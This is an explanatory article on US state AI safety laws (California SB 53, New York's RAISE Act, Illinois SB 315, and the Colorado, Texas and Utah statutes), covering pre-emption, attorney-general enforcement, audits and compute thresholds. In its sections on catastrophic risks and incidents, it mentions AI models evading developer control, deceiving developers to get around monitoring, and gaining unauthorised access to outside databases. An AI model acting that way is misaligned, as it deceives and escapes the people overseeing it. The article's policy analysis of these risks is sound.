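# State AI safety laws in the United States: the patchwork problem, limits on city rules, and enforcement by attorneys general

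## How states, cities and courts share power over AI

State AI safety laws set rules for companies that build or use artificial intelligence. Congress has passed no general statute on AI safety, so state legislatures have written their own. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models, and a larger group of states regulates how ordinary businesses use AI. Critics call the result a patchwork, meaning that state laws on the same conduct differ enough to raise the cost of complying with all of them. To judge that complaint, readers need to know who may make rules on AI and who may go to court when a company breaks them.

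### Three levels of government

The federal government has only the powers that the US Constitution grants it. The most useful of these for AI is the power to regulate commerce between the states, which almost certainly covers companies that sell their models nationwide. States don't need a specific grant, because they have a general power to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of their people, within limits such as the constitutional protection of free speech. Where Congress has not legislated, states can therefore usually pass their own laws without its permission.

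Cities and counties are in a weaker position than states. The US Constitution does not mention them. States create them and give them powers through state constitutions or statutes. In many states those powers include home rule, which lets a city or county legislate on local matters without first asking the state.

When two levels of government regulate the same thing, the higher one can displace the lower one's law, which is called pre-emption. Federal law can pre-empt state law because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. Congress can write pre-emption into a statute, or a court can infer it, for instance where a company cannot obey both the federal and the state rule. State legislatures can usually pre-empt city and county law more easily than Congress can pre-empt state law, because Congress must act within its listed powers, while the state itself created the cities and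 counties. The main obstacle is a state constitution that protects home rule.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. The act, known as SB 53, also overrides any city or county rule adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that specifically concerns how developers of the most powerful models manage catastrophic risk.

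### Who may sue

Legislatures also choose who may take a violator to court. Suppose a state law requires sauce labels to list mustard, which some people are allergic to. A company leaves mustard off the label, and a shopper falls ill.

The state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer and an elected official in most states, is the official most likely to act. The attorney general can ask a court to punish the company with a civil penalty, which requires no criminal conviction and goes to the government, not the shopper. If the labelling law provides for exclusive enforcement, only the attorney general may sue for that penalty, not the local district attorney or the shopper's city. The company then pays no penalty if the attorney general has more pressing cases. Under SB 53, which provides for exclusive enforcement, a court can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only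 in a case that the attorney general brings.

A private right of action lets a private person sue over a violation of a statute. If the labelling law contained one, the shopper could sue the company over the missing word and ask for compensation, or for a fixed sum per jar if the law set an amount. Other buyers might join her in a class action. A legislature can also allow both kinds of suit, so that the attorney general seeks penalties for the state and shoppers seek money for themselves.

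Even under exclusive enforcement, the shopper may be able to sue for negligence or a defective product if she can prove that the sauce made her ill, because those claims don't depend on the labelling law. Legislatures often make this explicit with a savings clause, a provision that keeps other legal duties and remedies in place. But a shopper who noticed the missing word and never opened the jar would probably have no case, and that gap matters a good deal for statutes meant to prevent harm.

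### Two families of statute

Frontier safety laws, one of two families of state AI laws, apply to a few companies and address catastrophic risks. The California, New York and Illinois statutes define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The laws rely mainly on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks,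 and must report serious incidents to the state.

General AI laws focus on what a business does with AI, regardless of who built the system. When SB 53 passed, the law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasted California's focus on the development of frontier models with the Colorado AI Act, which regulated the development and use of "high-risk" systems. Utah's simpler statute requires health professionals and others in regulated occupations to tell consumers at the start of an interaction that they are dealing with generative AI, while other businesses must say so when asked (Goodwin, 2026). California, Connecticut, New York, Oregon and Washington have begun to regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human relationship.

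California also has many general AI laws. The Governor of California's press release *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (30 September 2026) announced several new statutes. One bars employers from relying on AI alone when they discipline or dismiss a worker. Another protects doctors' freedom to use their own judgment when an AI tool advises on a patient.

Several such laws can apply to a hospital that has never trained a model, or to a small employer that uses a scheduling tool. Few of them apply to training a very large model before anyone outside the company uses it. Fifty differing state laws would therefore burden quite different companies depending on the family, and evidence about one family is of little use for judging the other. A few statutes fit neither family. For example, the same September batch requires companies that make synthetic genes to verify their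 customers, which guards against a catastrophe that AI might assist but places the duty on another industry.

### From SB 1047 to three frontier laws

California's legislature first tried a much stronger frontier law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to cover models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure they could shut the model down. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable harms and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis *SB 53* (2025), a new Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated by regulation which models the law covered. Developers would have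 sent their safety plans to the attorney general. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could also have held developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. The bill passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that a law confined to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted",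 especially if Congress did nothing, provided it rested on evidence.

To supply that evidence, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford (who had opposed SB 1047), Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, set out eight principles around the motto "trust but verify" and declined to argue for or against any particular bill. Because developers know their models best, the report recommended that the state have them publish how they manage risk and that outsiders have the means to check what they publish.

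In their report, Bommasani and colleagues supported compulsory disclosure with historical examples, including tobacco and oil companies that kept damaging research from the public, and with a 2024 index of how much AI developers reveal. Developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release. To avoid a patchwork of rules that would create needless compliance work for developers, the report also urged California to align its standards with those of other jurisdictions.

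Wiener rewrote SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The act took up three of them fairly directly:

- Large frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks, and a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model.
- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds, among them a loss of control that causes death or injury.
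- Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents gain protection from retaliation if they report a serious danger.

SB 53 does much less on outside checking, the "verify" half of the motto. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk and disclose how far they were involved with a new model, but it need not hire any. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that requirement among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The report's sixth principle named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The statute's preamble copies that sentence almost word for word but leaves out third-party evaluations.

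The report also called for thresholds that could change with the technology. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology recommends new definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The report also called for more openness about where developers get their training data. SB 53 doesn't address this, though a separate California statute already requires some disclosure.

Newsom's objection to which models SB 1047 targeted applies nearly as well to SB 53. The new law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it also misses small, specialised models that are dangerous. The California Legislature conceded in its findings that such models might one day need their own law. The bigger change was that SB 53 replaced SB 1047's proposed duty of care, and liability for breaching it, with a requirement that developers publish a plan, follow it and describe it truthfully. The other frontier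 bills of 2025 made the same shift, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted at the time that the new proposals had generally dropped developer liability, one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and an amendment rewrote it in March 2026. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, known as SB 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that Illinois requires third-party evaluation, while New York and California both dropped that requirement from their final texts.

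### The position in December 2026

One of the three frontier laws is in force, and the other two take effect within weeks.

| State | Frontier law | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | In stages from 1 January 2027 |

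*Regulating the Frontier* (22 October 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists three states that have enacted frontier AI laws. There is no sign of a fourth. Michigan's House Bill 4668, which would require outside audits, was not close to final approval when the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reviewed it in June 2026, and Massachusetts's S. 2630 was also at an early stage.

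California may soon diverge from the other two. Newsom recently signed two bills on outside checks of AI. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. On 18 November 2026 his administration went further and recommended baseline safety standards set by the state, compulsory independent testing, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. On 7 December, State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented a bill that would add transparency duties for frontier developers and limit some uses of computing power (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

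None of this is law yet. The Governor of California's November announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also calls for developers to have verified ways to shut down their models, and for the state to have the authority to order a shutdown in an emergency. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed two years earlier, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

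## What the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois require

The three frontier laws share most of their wording. The New York and Illinois legislatures copied California's definitions almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the RAISE Act its present text, also repeats California's finding that AI may help to forecast and prevent wildfires. The laws differ mainly in how quickly developers must report incidents, whether they must register with the state, and whether anyone independent checks their work.

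### Who falls under the laws

The 10^26-operation threshold applies only to foundation models, the statutes' term for general-purpose models trained on broad data. The laws would not cover a system that only predicts protein structures, no matter how much computing power its training used.

The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, a stage in which the developer rewards the model for good results. A developer can't stay under the threshold by training a model in two large steps and counting only one. The statutes don't mention computing power used for failed experiments or for generating training data, which leaves some room for argument when a model is near the threshold.

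In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing power. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably is not one, because the definition depends on the computing power the company itself uses.

The $500 million revenue test includes affiliates' revenue, so a research subsidiary with no sales counts as a large frontier developer if its parent earns enough. An independent start-up that has raised billions but sells little does not qualify. It must still publish a short report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the attorney general can seek the statutes' main civil penalties only from large frontier developers, so a start-up that ignored these duties would face little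 risk of penalty under the statutes themselves.

New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts accredited colleges doing academic research and Empire AI, a research computing consortium. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

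High casualties or damage alone don't make a risk catastrophic under the three laws. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

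The laws exclude risks from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

If a criminal gang directs a model through every step of an attack on a power grid, the attack probably falls outside the definition, because people were overseeing the model. The definition also excludes harms that build up over separate incidents, such as a series of suicides to which a chatbot contributes.

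The definition of a critical safety incident, which a developer must report, is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The only incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

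If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would therefore have no duty under these laws to report it until someone was hurt. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California is carrying out SB 53, notes that models have already exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such a break-in would not by itself trigger a report either. GovAI says SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks to guide later policy. If so, the definition is too narrow for that purpose, because near misses are much more common than disasters and states will hear about few of them.

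### The duties in order

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics. Most concern how the developer handles a new model, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it uses outside assessors. Others concern the security of unreleased weights, the response to incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

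None of the laws sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop. A developer could publish a framework with high thresholds and weak safeguards and still comply, as long as it addressed each required topic and did what it promised. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of their approach. That may give New York's attorney general slightly stronger grounds to challenge a vague framework.

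A frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report covers basic product information: the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers already publish with most major models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format.

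Developers must publish a transparency report only when they make a model available for outsiders to use. A developer could run a new model internally for months, for instance to write code or help design its successor, without publishing one. To cover that period, the laws require large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state, whereas in New York the state must agree to it. The summaries are confidential.

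All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. California gives them 15 days from discovering the incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, but each state's agency must give the governor and legislators an anonymised summary every year.

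The laws also prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks either. A statement made in good faith does not break the rule if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. None of the three laws requires the state to approve a redaction beforehand.

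In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the agency's costs. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more, while a publicly traded company must name only those who own at least 50%. Neither statute sets the fee, but each share could be substantial because so few companies will share the costs. California requires neither the statement nor the payment.

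New York's agency can also add to the duties. The New York State Senate's text lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as having developers provide information after an incident or copies of their frameworks. The agencies in California and Illinois have no comparable general power, so New York's law is the most likely of the three to expand without new legislation.

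### Dates, agencies and deadlines

Illinois phases in its duties, and law firms' summaries differ on when each one starts. The dates below come from the law itself, Public Act 104-0538. It sets separate dates for the framework, the audit and the disclosure statement. The other duties start when the act takes effect.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
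| Safety framework | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports, ban on misleading statements | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Disclosure statement and fee | None | From 1 January 2027; renewal every two years | From 1 January 2027; renewal every year |
| Receiving agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
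| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Agency's first yearly summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

In Illinois, a large frontier developer that releases a model in 2027 must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, even though the state won't require a framework until 2028. This mismatch should cause little trouble, because any such developer that operates in California already needs one.

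### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer if that is later. Each year the audit runs as follows:

1. The developer hires an auditor with access to people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings.
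2. The developer gives the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect secrets, it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking or copying.
3. The auditor writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied. The report must explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework, and describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.
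4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general.
5. The developer keeps the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

The audit tests compliance with the section of the act that requires the framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries and bans misleading statements. That section also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the auditor must check what the company did as well as what it wrote. Neither California's nor New York's law goes nearly that far. For example, a developer that had promised to test whether each model could help with biological weapons would have to show the auditor that it had run the tests.

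But the auditor has no mandate to judge the framework's quality, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework would pass. The compulsory audit need not cover incident reporting, which is in a different section of the act. A bad audit report does not block a model's release. The developer also chooses its auditor, which gives auditors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient, even though the fee doesn't depend on the result. State officials generally see the redacted version of the report, which makes leniency harder for them to notice.

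### California's new laws on auditors

SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors but do not require audits. Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as the country's first framework for independent assessment of AI safety risks and a response to federal inaction.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) is more modest. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff and are independent of the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing organisations that mislead it, have conflicts of interest or do not meet proper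 standards. Designated organisations will report on their methods every year.

SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations. The incentive to do so is mostly legal. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI system, the fact that it had an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. A company that expects lawsuits might therefore pay for an audit.

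AB 1405's register of auditors must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can't assess systems they helped to build. Anyone who held a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing that former employer, and auditors may not seek work with a company while auditing it. The auditor's report must explain what it could not examine and why, which could be useful if a developer withholds access. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules from the register, although licensed accountants mostly answer to their own professional board.

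AB 1405's register of auditors would matter to frontier developers mainly when one voluntarily paid for a check on its compliance with SB 53. The register probably would not cover an audit under Illinois's law, since auditors would have to list the California laws under which they work. But the two statutes would save time if California later made audits compulsory, as the Governor's November recommendations suggest it might.

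### How the bills narrowed

In July 2025, amendments expanded California's SB 53 into a transparency bill for the largest AI companies, as Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. By the time it passed in September, it had lost its audit requirement, its protection for contractors who raise concerns, and a lower revenue threshold that would have put more companies under the full set of duties. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

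The loss of contractors' protection may matter because developers often pay outsiders to attack a model and look for dangerous behaviour before release. These outsiders may know as much about the model's risks as anyone on the staff, but the act protects only employees.

New York removed more from its law. The text that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have let a court decide that a model was too dangerous to release, which none of the three laws now allows. The 2026 amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and added the disclosure statements and the new office with power to make rules.

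The leading developers' positions shifted as the bills changed. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic concluded after late amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. On SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed up to comparable federal or European commitments. Anthropic endorsed the bill the following month. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised the RAISE Act as too broad when it passed in June 2025. By the time Hochul signed it that December, with an agreement to bring it closer to California's law, both companies expressed support and asked Congress for a national standard.

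Their support for the final versions is not very surprising. The California Legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks, so SB 53 mostly required them to continue an existing practice, and it imposed the same requirement on competitors that disclosed less. Requiring an independent audit or banning unreasonably risky models would have placed a greater burden on the major developers.

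### When a leading model falls below the threshold

The frontier laws are based on the assumption that the most capable models take the most computing power to train. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), gave a strong reason to doubt this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026: most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing power used to train them had typically been too high.

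The figure seems to match the way the statutes count. On the online forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed to a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Readers there could only guess which models exceeded the threshold. One thought that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, might have exceeded it.

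Suppose, then, that Anthropic has trained at least one model above the threshold and releases another just below it. Anthropic is still a large frontier developer because of the bigger model. But nearly all the duties concern frontier models, so most of them fall away for the smaller one:

- Anthropic's safety framework need not cover it, and Illinois's auditor need not look at it.
- Anthropic need not publish a transparency report when it releases the model.
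- It need not send the state summaries of the risks from using the model internally.
- It need not report incidents involving the model, even if people die. California and Illinois encourage such reports but don't require them.

The ban on misleading statements probably wouldn't cover a false claim about the smaller model's dangers either, because the laws define catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models. If Anthropic's published framework promised to cover all its models, the attorney general could argue that the company failed to comply with the framework by breaking that promise. Anthropic could challenge that argument, since the statutes require a framework only for frontier models.

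Anthropic must still do everything the laws require for its bigger model, keep its disclosure statements in New York and Illinois up to date, and tell the truth about whether it follows its framework. California's protections for employees also still apply, because they refer to foundation models of any size. A safety researcher at Anthropic who warned the attorney general about a catastrophic risk from the smaller model would be protected from retaliation. Illinois's equivalent provisions use the narrower definition of a frontier model, but its general whistleblower statute protects employees who report serious dangers to public safety. The RAISE Act contains no employee protections.

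A developer that has never trained or begun training a model above the compute threshold has none of these duties, however capable its models are. Even California's employee protections do not apply, because they bind only frontier developers.

Anthropic would probably publish a system card for the smaller model anyway, as it did before any law required one. But SB 53 was meant to end reliance on developers' goodwill. This is also a more serious problem for the laws than the small, specialised models Newsom worried about when he vetoed SB 1047, because Kaplan was describing general-purpose models from one of the leading developers.

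California will have the first chance to respond. The Department of Technology's first yearly recommendations on the definitions are due by 1 January 2027 and are meant to ensure that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The present computing-power figure already looks out of date by that test. The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that a law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers can predict their computing power fairly well because they plan their training runs, but it is hard for outsiders to verify, as the mistaken estimates of Anthropic's models suggest.

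The legislature could lower the computing-power threshold. The law would then cover more small companies, but they would have only the lighter duties as long as the $500 million revenue test stayed in place. The bigger problem is that a lower threshold would also go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power.

A legal threshold could also measure the model itself. Kaplan's article discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers use it to set common limits on how fast they advance. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a threshold based on it alone would miss dangerous abilities gained later in training. Outsiders would also find the loss hard to check.

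Changes will take longer in New York and Illinois. New York's agency can recommend them in its first yearly report, due from January 2028, and Illinois's agency can do so in a report due by January 2029. New York could use its rulemaking power to demand more information before then, but the RAISE Act applies only to frontier models as the statute defines them. In all three states, only the legislature can change the figure of 10^26.

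## General AI laws in Colorado, Texas, Utah and Connecticut

General AI laws apply to employers, landlords, banks and clinics that use AI on the public, and to the companies that sell them the tools. Colorado, Texas, Utah and Connecticut have each passed one, and the four have little in common. Colorado requires notices and explanations when software influences an important decision about someone. Texas prohibits building or using AI for certain harmful purposes. Utah requires some businesses to disclose that a customer is talking to AI. Connecticut combined many separate measures in one act.

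### Colorado's first attempt

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI. SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It targeted algorithmic discrimination, defined as unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic such as race or age. Because the definition included "impact", a system's results could count as discrimination even if nobody intended it.

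The act placed duties on developers and deployers, the businesses that use AI systems. Both had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and tell the attorney general within 90 days if they learned of any. Deployers also had to adopt a risk-management policy, regularly assess each system's impact, and give people who received an unfavourable decision the reasons and a chance to appeal. Some deployers with fewer than 50 full-time staff were exempt from the policy and assessment requirements.

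Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and expected lawmakers to revise it before it took effect on 1 February 2026. They tried in spring 2025 and again in a special session that August, but could not agree on how to divide responsibility between developers and deployers. They agreed only to postpone the start date to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and a federal court halted enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the old act that summer, according to *Colorado's AI Landscape* by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

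### What replaced it

Colorado's legislature passed *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the state's 2024 AI act, on 12 May 2026, and Governor Polis signed it two days later. The new rules start on 1 January 2027 and apply to decisions made from that date. The 2024 act is not repealed until the same day, so on paper it has been law since 30 June.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay the start date. The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by 1 January. According to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026), the next step in the lawsuit comes 28 days after he finishes his rules for the old act or its successor.

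The new act covers "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other output that helps someone make a decision about an individual. It applies to decisions in seven areas: education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. It drops legal services, which the 2024 act covered. The output must also "materially influence" the decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. An employer might argue that its recruiters treat a score as only a hint, so the act's reach will depend heavily on how the attorney general and the courts interpret that phrase.

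A deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses such a tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what was decided and what part the tool played. That person can then correct factual errors in the data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the tool, must look at the underlying evidence, and may not default to the tool's output. The deployer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

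Developers must give deployers the information they need to do all this, including the tool's intended uses, its known limitations, the kinds of data used to train it, and notice of significant updates. A developer has these duties only if it marketed, configured, or sold the tool for such decisions. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can stay outside the act by not offering it for these decisions and banning that use in its terms.

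The new act drops the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk-management policies, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. It leaves discrimination to the state's existing civil rights law and requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer according to what each did. A developer is not liable if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer never intended or advertised. Neither side can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination.

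Hospitals and insurers are exempt from much of the act, but not when they hire staff. The attorney general alone enforces the new duties. For the fiscal year in which the act takes effect, the legislature gave his department $46,190, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### Texas: prohibitions that depend on intent

An early Texas draft, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, resembled Colorado's first model and also defined algorithmic discrimination by differential treatment or impact. Businesses objected to the bill that followed, and it did not pass. Its sponsor, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, introduced HB 149 in 2025, which dropped the impact assessments and most of the duties to notify consumers. The House passed it 146–3 and the Senate 31–0, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026.

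The final version, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, applies to almost anyone who develops or deploys AI in Texas or does business there. It prohibits them from:

- developing or deploying AI in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime;
- developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class;
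- developing or deploying AI with the sole intent of impairing someone's constitutional rights;
- developing or distributing AI with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes, or intentionally offering a chatbot that describes sexual conduct while imitating a child.

"Sole intent" is a very hard test to meet. A company that sells an image generator for advertising, knowing that some customers make unlawful deepfakes with it, probably doesn't break this rule because it has another purpose. Under the act, a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, does not by itself prove intent to discriminate.

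Public bodies face stricter rules. They must tell people when they are interacting with AI, and they may not use AI to give people social scores. Health care providers must also tell patients when they use AI in treatment. The act does not require other private businesses to disclose their use of AI. It also overrides city and county rules on the use of AI.

Before suing, the attorney general must notify the company in writing and give it 60 days to fix the violation, known as a cure period. The company avoids a lawsuit if it corrects the problem, documents how it did so and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. Otherwise it faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues.

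A company also has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing or feedback, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised risk-management framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. This gives companies some reason to adopt a framework, although the act doesn't require one.

HB 149 also set up a regulatory sandbox, in which an approved company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without the licences it would normally need, as long as it reports to the state every quarter. The state can't punish the company for breaking a waived rule, but the act's own prohibitions still apply. Since the act requires little paperwork from private companies, the sandbox will probably help most in fields with heavy licensing, such as medicine and finance.

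### Utah: a disclosure law and a failed frontier bill

In 2024 Utah became the first state to pass a law aimed specifically at generative AI, and the legislature narrowed it a year later. The current text, the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires disclosure of AI use on request only in consumer transactions, and only when the person asks clearly. Licensed professionals must disclose it without being asked only in "high-risk" interactions, such as those that involve collecting health or financial data or giving medical, legal or financial advice.

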